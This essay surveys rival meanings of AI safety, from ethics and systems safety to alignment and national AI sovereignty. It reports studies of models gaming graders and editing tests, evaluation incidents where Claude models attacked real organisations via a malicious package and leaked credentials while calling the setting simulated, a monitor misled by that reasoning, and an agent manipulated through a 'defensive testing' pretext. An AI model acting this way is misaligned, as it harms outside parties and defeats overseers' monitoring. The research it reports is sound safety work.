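Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about human extinction from AI for more than two decades, told the journalist Reed Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans need different names, because it is "usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Albergotti (2024) agrees in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, and compares the field to the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. Nobody expects that agency also to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions.

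Yudkowsky's example is well chosen. Hate speech and bomb-making instructions may have a common cause in the training text, but a biased loan model and a superintelligent system that resists shutdown have much less in common. A lender can measure approval rates for different groups and correct its model after a mistake, whereas nobody would be left to correct a system that had caused human extinction. The two problems could still belong to one field, since medicine includes both skin complaints and heart surgery and has a separate name for each specialism.

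Harding and Kirk-Giannini wouldn't be satisfied with that compromise. They reject any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name, and say AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. A new label therefore wouldn't end the disagreement, which is about how to organise the work.

The dispute over scope is also about motives. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers on AI bias were widening every term for preventing extinction to kill those efforts. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, by contrast told Albergotti that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. Both accounts are too simple. One influential use of the term was narrow from early on, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set fairness and privacy aside in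 2016, but the company teams Nelson mentions had their own tradition.

This quarrel is part of a longer one between people who work on "AI ethics" and people who work on "AI safety". It became more visible in March 2023, when an open letter with over 30,000 signatures called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes how ethics researchers objected that the letter emphasised speculative risks over harm the industry was already doing. The opposing complaint is that working only on present harms is futile if a much larger disaster is coming. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the dispute to one factual disagreement, over how likely people are to build agents they can't control. The two groups also tend to have different values. Safety researchers seek to protect the greatest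 number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are already worst off.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authors across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. About half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, which suggests some overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the abstracts of 1,770 ethics and 1,780 safety papers. Researchers in both fields studied unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The safety papers had also become more like the ethics papers over time, though AI writing tools may account for some of the recent similarity. These studies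 support Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim that the two fields have common problems, but they don't measure how much harm the separation causes, which the argument from purpose B would need.

### Concept creep

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) examines how "safety" came to cover so much. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful one. The word then crept horizontally to new kinds of cases, such as workplace bullying among adults and online abuse, and vertically to milder cases, such as unintentional or one-time acts.

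Fearnley and Habli use the definition from safety science as their starting point for judging whether the meaning of "safety" has gradually broadened. In that field, a safe system is one that doesn't cause an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. International standards for electronic safety systems and for cars rely on this definition. Harm to health mainly means death, injury and severe psychological damage.

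Compared with that baseline, AI safety has expanded horizontally to include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring or damage to democracy, and vertically to include milder effects on people's moods and emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli also count existential risk as horizontal creep. They point out that writers on existential risk worry about humanity losing its agency and its capacity to create value, as well as about people dying, which is the most traditional safety concern. On their account, Yudkowsky's preferred meaning is also an expansion of the older one.

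Proponents of the wider concept see two benefits. Risk assessments can cover more of the ways AI does harm, including how one risk makes another worse. Developers also have to be clearer in their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Because "safe" could refer to many kinds of harm, a developer has to say which ones it has reduced, for whom, and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

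The problems with this broad definition start with conflict inside the field and overload. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas said that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Combining so many values can hide trade-offs. For example, a single safety score might rise because a model has become less biased, even though it has also become easier to misuse. Combining them can also help companies present a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety. This is safety-washing caused by too broad a definition, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini blame one that is too narrow.

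A field that covers every harm from AI can still rank some as more urgent than others, so defenders of the broad view can answer the objection that it takes on too much. Ranking harms requires a common measure, though, and people don't agree on how many unfair loan refusals equal a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. A narrower field avoids some of these comparisons, but a government that funds several fields still has to make them.

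Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the expansion is good or bad overall. Their method wouldn't settle this, since a word's meaning can widen for good reasons, such as new kinds of harm from new technology. They also don't count how often people used the word in each sense. They compare a definition from one field with selected documents from another, so some of the "creep" may be a difference that always existed between safety engineers and AI researchers. They warn that a concept in which "everything is a safety issue" would be useless in practice, but also that the traditional concept would miss real harm from AI.

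### What researchers study under the name

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed published research to test the idea that AI safety is mainly about extinction. They searched two academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,783 papers. After screening, they kept 383 and sorted them by the type of risk each addressed.

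| Type of risk | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | Mislabelled data or corrupted inputs |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | A model whose reasoning nobody can inspect |
| System misspecification | 66 | Wrong requirements or a poor choice of model |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | An agent's goals conflict with people's preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 | An agent breaks a safety limit while learning |
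| Adversarial attack | 49 | Someone poisons the training data |
| Non-stationary distribution | 47 | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | An agent tampers with its own reward |

The counts add up to 475 because some papers address several risks. The few papers that deal directly with extinction are in the smallest group. The most common methods were applied algorithms, with 115 papers, and simulated agents, with 86. Only seven papers tested systems in the real world. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older work on making technology reliable, and that the field should welcome people who don't share the concern about extinction.

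The search terms influenced this result. They included "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary work on accuracy, but not "fairness", "bias" or "privacy". The review also left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. It is good evidence that peer-reviewed safety research covers much more than extinction, but it doesn't show that researchers already treat social harms as part of safety.

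Silva and Oduro drew the boundary differently, putting most reliability work in a separate class, and still found little work directly on catastrophe. Of the 2,182 papers they classed as safety, only 28 were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or controlling untrusted models. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability (how models work inside), red teaming or alignment training. Such work could reduce many kinds of harm, which fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point that the field's techniques aren't specific to preventing catastrophe.

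### The systems-safety alternative

Safety engineers also take a broad view, but instead of listing every harm, they look at everything that determines whether a particular system does harm, including its users, its operators and the rules they follow. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) starts from an international standard that defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable by society's current values. The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of a whole system, never of a single component.

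Singhal argues that, by that standard, AI companies' safety frameworks provide something closer to security. The company sets the limits and checks whether its model stays within them. Passing that check doesn't show that society would accept the remaining risk. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but people's safety from guns also depends on laws, training and social norms. Singhal accepts that a company's limits can reduce real risk but objects to treating them as sufficient.

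Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, makes the political case for this approach. Legislators can regulate failures they can observe, with tools such as incident reports and certification, without first agreeing on the probability of extinction. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that such fixes won't scale to superintelligence by arguing that aviation safety also developed gradually, through decades of learning from failures. That works only if people survive the failures and can learn from them, so the answer is much stronger for AI medical scribes than for a system that could permanently escape human control.

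Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to making engineering methods a requirement for belonging to the field, because this would exclude philosophical work on why an AI might seek power and many proposals for governing AI. They also think traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of a harmful autonomous agent. These objections count against the strictest form of the systems view, but an engineer can accept them and still insist on a system-level test. The two sides are partly defining different things. The Safety Conception is a way to classify research projects, and a hospital can't use it to determine whether its assistant is safe enough to use. Safety engineers try to answer that question by comparing the remaining risk with what people will tolerate.

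General-purpose models make the comparison difficult. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a system's risks without knowing the conditions it is meant for, and a model that can do almost anything isn't meant for any particular conditions. Khlaaf proposes borrowing a method from self-driving cars, whose developers specify the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle. A developer could likewise specify that a medical assistant is for summarising consultations in English with a doctor checking each note, and then assess that use. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

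Khlaaf also argues that alignment and safety are different properties. A requirement describes what designers want a system to do, while a safety requirement limits the harm it may do in the process. For instance, a self-driving car has to move into the correct lane before a turn, but a separate safety rule forbids it from crossing a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve too sharply. If the designers left out the safety rule, the car could change lanes exactly as they intended and still cause a crash.

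## Safety as technical alignment

People who put alignment at the centre of AI safety worry more about a system that pursues something its designers never asked for, and performs well enough to pass their tests, than about one like that car, which made the lane change its designers asked for. They want intent alignment, which means that a system tries to do what its developers or users intend. A system without it can still give good results for years.

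### Two ways to get the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, developers set a modern language model many tasks, score the results and adjust its parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They don't write a goal into the model directly. This process can go wrong in two ways, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives examples of both.

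The score may reward the wrong thing. Redwood Research, a safety lab, rewarded two models for code that passed automated tests, and both learned to edit the test files. A developer who notices this can fix the scoring.

Even when the score is right, the system may learn a different goal that happens to earn it. One game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right-hand end of the level. An image classifier meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

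Moving the coin reveals the flaw in the first of these systems, and testing on X-rays from a new hospital reveals the flaw in the second. A model whose goal is the score itself is much harder to detect. Højmark and colleagues call such a model a reward-seeker. It works out what its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards and produces that, so it does what the developer wants as long as that is what the grader rewards.

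### Two assistants with the same test results

Suppose a company trains two assistants to check hospital prescriptions. Assistant A warns the doctor when the patient's record shows that a dose is dangerous, while Assistant B does so when it predicts that whoever is grading it will approve. The company tests both on 10,000 prescriptions, 500 of them dangerous, and a pharmacist with plenty of time grades every answer against the record. The pharmacist approves of a warning exactly when the dose is dangerous, so A and B flag the same 500 prescriptions.

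The hospital then uses the assistants on night shifts, where their only grade is a rating from the doctor who wrote the prescription. Of the next 10,000 doses, another 500 are dangerous. In 400 of these cases, the doctor has made a slip and is glad to be warned. In the other 100, the doctor is sure of the dose and rates any warning a nuisance.

| | Tests graded by the pharmacist | Night shifts rated by the doctor |
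|---|---|---|
| Dangerous doses | 500 | 500 |
| Assistant A warns about | 500 | 500 |
| Assistant B warns about | 500 | 400 |

More testing of the same kind wouldn't help, because B's failure rate under the conditions of the test really is zero. The company could have the pharmacist check a million more prescriptions and the two assistants would still be tied. If the doctors graded them instead, B would score higher.

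### The case for putting alignment first

The hospital would probably find out about B eventually. Patients would fall ill, somebody would review the night shifts, and the company would retrain the assistant or the hospital would replace it. That recovery depends on people still being able to notice and correct the fault.

The strongest argument for the alignment view concerns systems capable enough to stop their operators from correcting them. As Bostrom argued, more resources and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal. A system whose goal differs from its operators' therefore has a reason to behave well while they can still retrain it, and to stop once they can't. An output filter blocks what its makers recognise as dangerous, but a capable system can reach its goal through steps that each look harmless. Legal ownership doesn't protect a company or government that has lost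 control of its system. The damage could also be permanent. If all this is right, even a modest probability of such a failure could outweigh many smaller and more certain harms.

Experts disagree about how modest the probability is. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held in 2023 and early 2024. Seven accepted the story of takeover by a misaligned AI to some degree. Adam Gleave thought that even a system about as capable as himself could pose a serious risk if it could copy itself and run cheaply. Two explicitly rejected the story, and some stressed other dangers, such as misuse, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence. The interviewer picked people who already took existential risk from AI seriously, and nobody from Yudkowsky's institute was available, so the sample is a poor guide to opinion in the whole field. The interviews still show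 that a person can worry about extinction and doubt that misalignment is the most likely cause.

Yudkowsky's minimal standard is only that an AI not kill everyone. He has said he would accept a system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, as long as it could carry out a task powerful enough to end the danger from other AI projects. Requiring such a task makes the standard hard to meet, because anyone can build a harmless AI that does nothing useful. A risk that high would be unacceptable in aviation, and accepting it makes sense only given his belief that current methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

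Some people who share that belief expect that a team able to reach even odds could quickly do much better. They compare the problem to a calculation that is right slightly more than half the time, which can be made reliable by repeating it and taking the majority answer. But repetition helps only when the errors are independent. Copies of one model would probably make the same errors, and a fatal error would prevent any further attempts.

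### Learning to please the grader

To tell assistant A from assistant B, a tester has to change what the assistant expects of its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark and colleagues, who work at the safety lab Apollo Research and at OpenAI, did this with saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. The method has three steps:

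1. Generate a large set of fictional memos, articles and papers implying that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. Make a second set with the two preferences swapped.
2. Train one copy of the model further on the first set, and another copy on the second.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership want, not how an AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. They also had to make the grader's preferences conflict with the leadership's. A model that learns only that the grader likes something may infer that users like it too, in which case even an aligned model would change its behaviour.

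In the main test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. The table shows the share of about 300 runs in which it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
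| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early copy's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late copy's odds by nearly 70. The 9% is not very reassuring, because in that version of the documents OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, and the late copy mostly sided with the grader whichever way the two disagreed. Its honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify regulatory reports, produced the same pattern.

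To check whether later copies of the model simply absorb documents better, Højmark and colleagues used harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, to set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another in pairs. The model increasingly sided with the grader over the training run, while its choices in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on some coding tests and doubtful on others. The method also ranked Redwood's test-editing models as expected. For one of them, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model before its test-editing training.

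This is good evidence that ordinary training for capability can produce something like assistant B. But it comes from a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the copies were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues expect that future models may detect the implanted beliefs, which would stop the method from working.

### Claude models on the real internet

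Mistakes in cybersecurity testing provided a less artificial case. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The tests were run with an outside partner, Irregular, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and two of the organisations had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic published a full alignment assessment. By then it had found a fourth incident, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

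All four incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated target and find a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

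The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, registered with a disposable email address instead, and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them probably security companies' scanners. One leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database.

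Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was a simulation. If that was an honest mistake, the failure was one of competence, and Anthropic's first account came close to saying so. The September assessment withdrew that account, because further experiments pointed to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, meaning that the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue:

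- Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time.
- Researchers replayed the moment when it committed to the PyPI plan, with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that this might be so rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before.
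- A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, and in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

Stating plainly that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route every time, but in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that it was attacking a real company, which had nearly the same name as the fictional target, and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company's site 69% of the time. Anthropic calls this reckless because the model hardly ever asked whether it had permission. The rate fell to 23% when a notice on the site forbade access, and to zero when a note from the operator did.

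Anthropic then built a simulation of the exercise and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The comparison between models is more informative than the rates themselves, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and a model that called the setting fake was right this time.

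Mythos 5 also stood out in outside testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, this time deliberately giving them internet access. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions.

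The incidents support the limited claim that a capable model can pursue its assigned task past the point where its developers would want it to stop, and can explain away evidence that it should stop. None of them amounts to an attempted takeover. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies and no attempt to hide anything.

### Methods that follow from the alignment view

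If the danger is a wrong goal, the obvious remedy is better training. In one method, Anthropic makes ordinary tasks impossible for a legitimate reason and rewards the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few such tasks and another without them. It released the version without them because staff found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now considers this decision a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy from the middle of Mythos 5's training and trained it on a wider range of these tasks. The copy's score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 out of 10 to 2.8, while the released model scored 4.1.

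As assistant B illustrates, a reward-seeker trained this way may learn only that graders reward it for stopping. Alignment researchers therefore also use interpretability. One of Anthropic's tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. In 44 of these, the tool found signs that the model registered the environment as real. But the tool's translations sometimes contain fabricated details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

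Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise work that people can't check in full, for instance by having one model examine another's output. Anthropic already depends on this, since nobody can read 481 million transcripts. Such supervision can fail. In the PyPI incident, a monitor built on an older Claude model flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the argument that everything was simulated. When researchers showed it only the actions, without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

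The alignment view's main contribution to policy has been the risk report, in which a developer argues publicly that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged that risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for models of summer 2025. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relied on a long chain of claims: that its models probably can't do much undetected, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour would probably have come to light, and that monitoring would probably contain misalignment that appears only in certain situations. The report lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

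Outside reviewers were only partly convinced. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

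If risk is low only because models have limited capabilities, it will not stay low as they improve, and it is hard to say what else would keep it low. UK AISI points out that an alignment test has to establish whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, which is much harder than establishing whether it could. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. Partly for this reason, many on this side of the debate want to slow development. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning after the summer's incidents to work on safety.

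### Aligned with whom?

Højmark and colleagues first had to decide who might have a claim on the model's loyalty. They chose the grader, the users and the developer, and admit that the list is incomplete. Real systems already rank these parties. When the team tried to train a version of an OpenAI model to put users first, the result was weaker than for the other parties, partly because earlier versions had tended to put OpenAI's policies above users' requests by default.

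In a hospital, a patient may want an AI assistant to leave a drinking problem out of the notes, the doctor may want complete notes, and the health ministry may want notes that help it cut costs. Better alignment techniques could make the assistant reliably follow any one of them, but they can't determine which one it ought to follow, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

Another difficulty is that intent alignment protects outsiders only as far as someone with influence over the model wants them protected. The owners of the fifteen systems that installed Mythos 5's package were neither users nor developers. Anthropic can call what happened to them misalignment because it intended its models not to attack strangers. If a developer had been indifferent to strangers, the same actions would have counted as aligned.

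Yudkowsky's minimal standard avoids much of the problem of whose goals count, since people with very different values can agree that they don't want everyone to die. But almost every decision about today's systems involves more than preventing that outcome, and for those decisions the problem becomes urgent.

### An obedient system and a harmful master

A model perfectly aligned with its user would help a ransomware gang competently and tirelessly. It would also help a government arrest its critics, without the risk that a human official might leak the plan, hesitate or resign. Progress on alignment could make both cases worse, because criminals and autocrats have so far had to rely on people, who sometimes refuse.

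Developers can respond by training a model to follow limits that its users can't override. This helps against the gang, unless the gang can remove the limits by retraining an open-weight model. It doesn't protect against a developer with bad intentions, or against whoever can give the developer orders. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon centers on who may set such limits.

Defenders of the alignment view can accept all this and still argue that alignment comes first, because who gives the orders matters only if the system carries them out. The strength of this argument depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Someone who expects the first very capable systems to pursue goals that nobody chose has good reason to treat the question of who controls those systems as secondary. Who the developers answer to should be a greater concern for anyone who expects them to get roughly the behaviour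 they train for, as the improvement from Mythos 5 to its successors might suggest. Højmark and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on that improvement, because a model that had merely learned what its graders reward would also improve on those tests.

Alignment covers the difference between what people intend a system to do and what it tries to do. Mythos 5 showed such a difference when it attacked strangers to finish an exercise, though the misconfigured network that let it reach them was an ordinary engineering fault. An assistant can be aligned and still misread an X-ray, lead a hospital to dismiss its secretaries by working as promised, or be switched off by a foreign government.

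## Safety as a country's independence from foreign AI

On the independence view, a foreign government's power to switch off a hospital's AI assistant is itself a safety problem. The view's first clear example was the US order of June 2026 against two Claude models.

The plainest statement of the argument appeared a week after the order, in Air Street Press' *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*. It compares everyone outside the United States and China to tenants who rent their intelligence from a landlord. The reasoning has four steps:

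1. Essential services increasingly run on foreign AI. Examples are a hospital triaging scans, a bank screening for fraud and a defence ministry planning for a conflict.
2. A foreign government can withdraw that AI at short notice.
3. Losing it suddenly would do serious harm.
4. A country is therefore safe only if it has a credible alternative at home.

"Credible" is a fairly modest standard. The essay accepts that Europe can't match American spending, and calls for a domestic model good enough for Europe to survive a cut-off and have something to bargain with. Its author is an investor who could gain from the proposed remedies, which include more government buying from AI companies and turning more university research into start-ups. The argument may still be right, but it needs evidence from people with less to gain.

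### From dependence to harm

The supply of frontier AI is concentrated. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run it, and that all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from those two countries. These figures don't measure how many hospitals or power grids would stop working without a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski call the national security exposure prospective and expect it to grow as models improve.

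It is now clear that a government can withdraw access, but people disagree about how likely this is to happen again. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) considers the fears overblown. Reiners argues that the June order was a hasty response to an alleged jailbreak, and that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have better ways than ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving them. This is a good reason to doubt that Washington will use AI access as a weapon, but it is less reassuring for a hospital, which would lose its assistant even if nobody meant to harm it. Woodward and Rogoyski add that China could also restrict its companies' models, and that AI companies have borrowed so heavily that some services could disappear for commercial reasons.

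Suddenly losing access to AI does more harm if people can no longer do the work without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before their centres introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The comparison wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* also cites a prospective trial that found no loss of skill. If the Polish result holds up, a hospital that lost its AI would be worse off than if it had never had any, at least until its doctors regained their skills.

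### When attackers keep their models

Woodward and Rogoyski think a cut-off would matter most in cyber security, because defenders could lose access while attackers keep it. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group misled Anthropic's coding agent by presenting the work as defensive testing, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Under an export control, attackers could still open ordinary accounts under false pretences, as this group did, or run an open-weight model that no government can recall, but a health ministry's security team would have to comply.

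Open-weight models are still well behind at this kind of work. British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, on a simulated company network with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models, with their safeguards off, averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest of them finished six or seven times in ten. The Zero Energy results suggest that the leading models have improved further since then. An attacker limited to open-weight models would therefore be behind too. The cut-off would favour attackers as much as Woodward and Rogoyski fear only if the attackers had frontier models themselves, through jailbreaks, false accounts or a hostile state's own programme.

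Their practical advice also weakens the case for a national model. The AI-run attacks observed so far have mostly exploited unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services. They think that, for a country with little money, a pound spent on fixing these problems almost certainly buys more protection today than one spent on training a model.

### What a country might control

AI depends on a chain of components, from chips to law, and control over each protects against a different danger.

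| Layer | What domestic control protects against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A foreign government blocking the sale of more processors | Any model that runs on somebody else's servers |
| Data centres | A foreign operator shutting down the site | The supply of imported chips |
| Data | Foreign access to sensitive records | The model that processes the records |
| Models | Withdrawal of a model hosted abroad | The computing power needed to run a stored copy |
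| Evaluation skill | Having to take the supplier's word for what a model can do | Access to the model, however well the country understands it |
| Law | Suppliers that refuse audits or ignore national rules | The practical ability to change supplier |

Cruzes points out that weakness in one layer limits what a country can achieve by controlling the layers above it. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that US controls on Nvidia chips considerably delayed Kazakhstan's plan for its first supercomputer. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that hardly any country could control every layer. Even the United States depends on factories in Taiwan for its most advanced chips.

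Words like "domestic" can have several meanings even within a single layer. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) notes that "compute sovereignty" can depend on where a data centre is, who owns it or who supplied the chips. An American company's data centre in Frankfurt is German only in its location. Microsoft lets customers of its "sovereign" cloud keep their own encryption keys, which stops Microsoft from reading their data but doesn't prevent the service from being shut off. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their European services in court. Meinhardt and colleagues treat such promises as an implicit admission that the services are still exposed to American law.

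The US government promotes its own version of AI sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, has told governments that they can have sovereign infrastructure, data, models and policies "within your borders, under your control" by buying American technology, according to Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) argues that these buyers decide how to configure and govern their systems, but the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud services remain American-made or American-controlled. Buyers gain most of what the data and law layers offer but little protection against being cut off from American technology.

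The ability to evaluate AI models is useful on every view of AI safety. Ito (2026), in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership*, argues that a country can't leave judgements about a model's usefulness and risks entirely to foreign companies or governments. An institute that can test a foreign model for dangerous outputs or signs of misalignment can also tell a hospital whether its backup model is good enough.

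### A model of how open to be

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat independence as a budgeting problem. Both work at the consultancy Accenture. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (*D*), computing power (*C*), control over models (*M*) and the fit between its AI and local languages and values (*N*). A weighted average gives a sovereignty index:

*S* = *w*<sub>D</sub>*D* + *w*<sub>C</sub>*C* + *w*<sub>M</sub>*M* + *w*<sub>N</sub>*N*, where the weights add up to 1.

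Spending raises each score with diminishing returns. The score for control over models also gets a bonus of *θDC*, because data (*D*) is of little use without computers (*C*) and vice versa. If *θ* is 0.5, the bonus is 0.08 for a country with plenty of data (0.8) and few computers (0.2), and 0.125 for a country with 0.5 of each.

The government also chooses its openness *O*, from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full participation in international AI. It tries to maximise

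*W* = *αS* + (1 − *α*)*g* ln(1 + *kO*) − *λpO*.

Here *α* is the weight on sovereignty relative to the benefits of openness. The size of those benefits depends on *g*, and *k* determines how quickly they level off. Each unit of openness adds an exposure cost *p*, and *λ* measures how much the government minds the risk. It should open up until a little more openness would add as much risk as benefit, which happens at

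*O*\* = (1 − *α*)*g*/(*λp*) − 1/*k*.

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1.

As an invented example, let *α* = 0.6, *g* = 1, *k* = 5, *p* = 0.5 and *λ* = 1. The best level of openness is 0.4/0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a foreign cut-off frightens the government into doubling *λ*, the best level falls to 0.4/1 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the government doubles *λ* again, it falls to 0.4/2 − 0.2 = 0.

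Singh and Sengupta conclude that complete isolation and full openness are rarely the best choice, but the formula alone doesn't establish that. In this example, the best choice lies strictly between the extremes only if *λ* is between about 0.67 and 4, and nobody has measured *λ* for any country.

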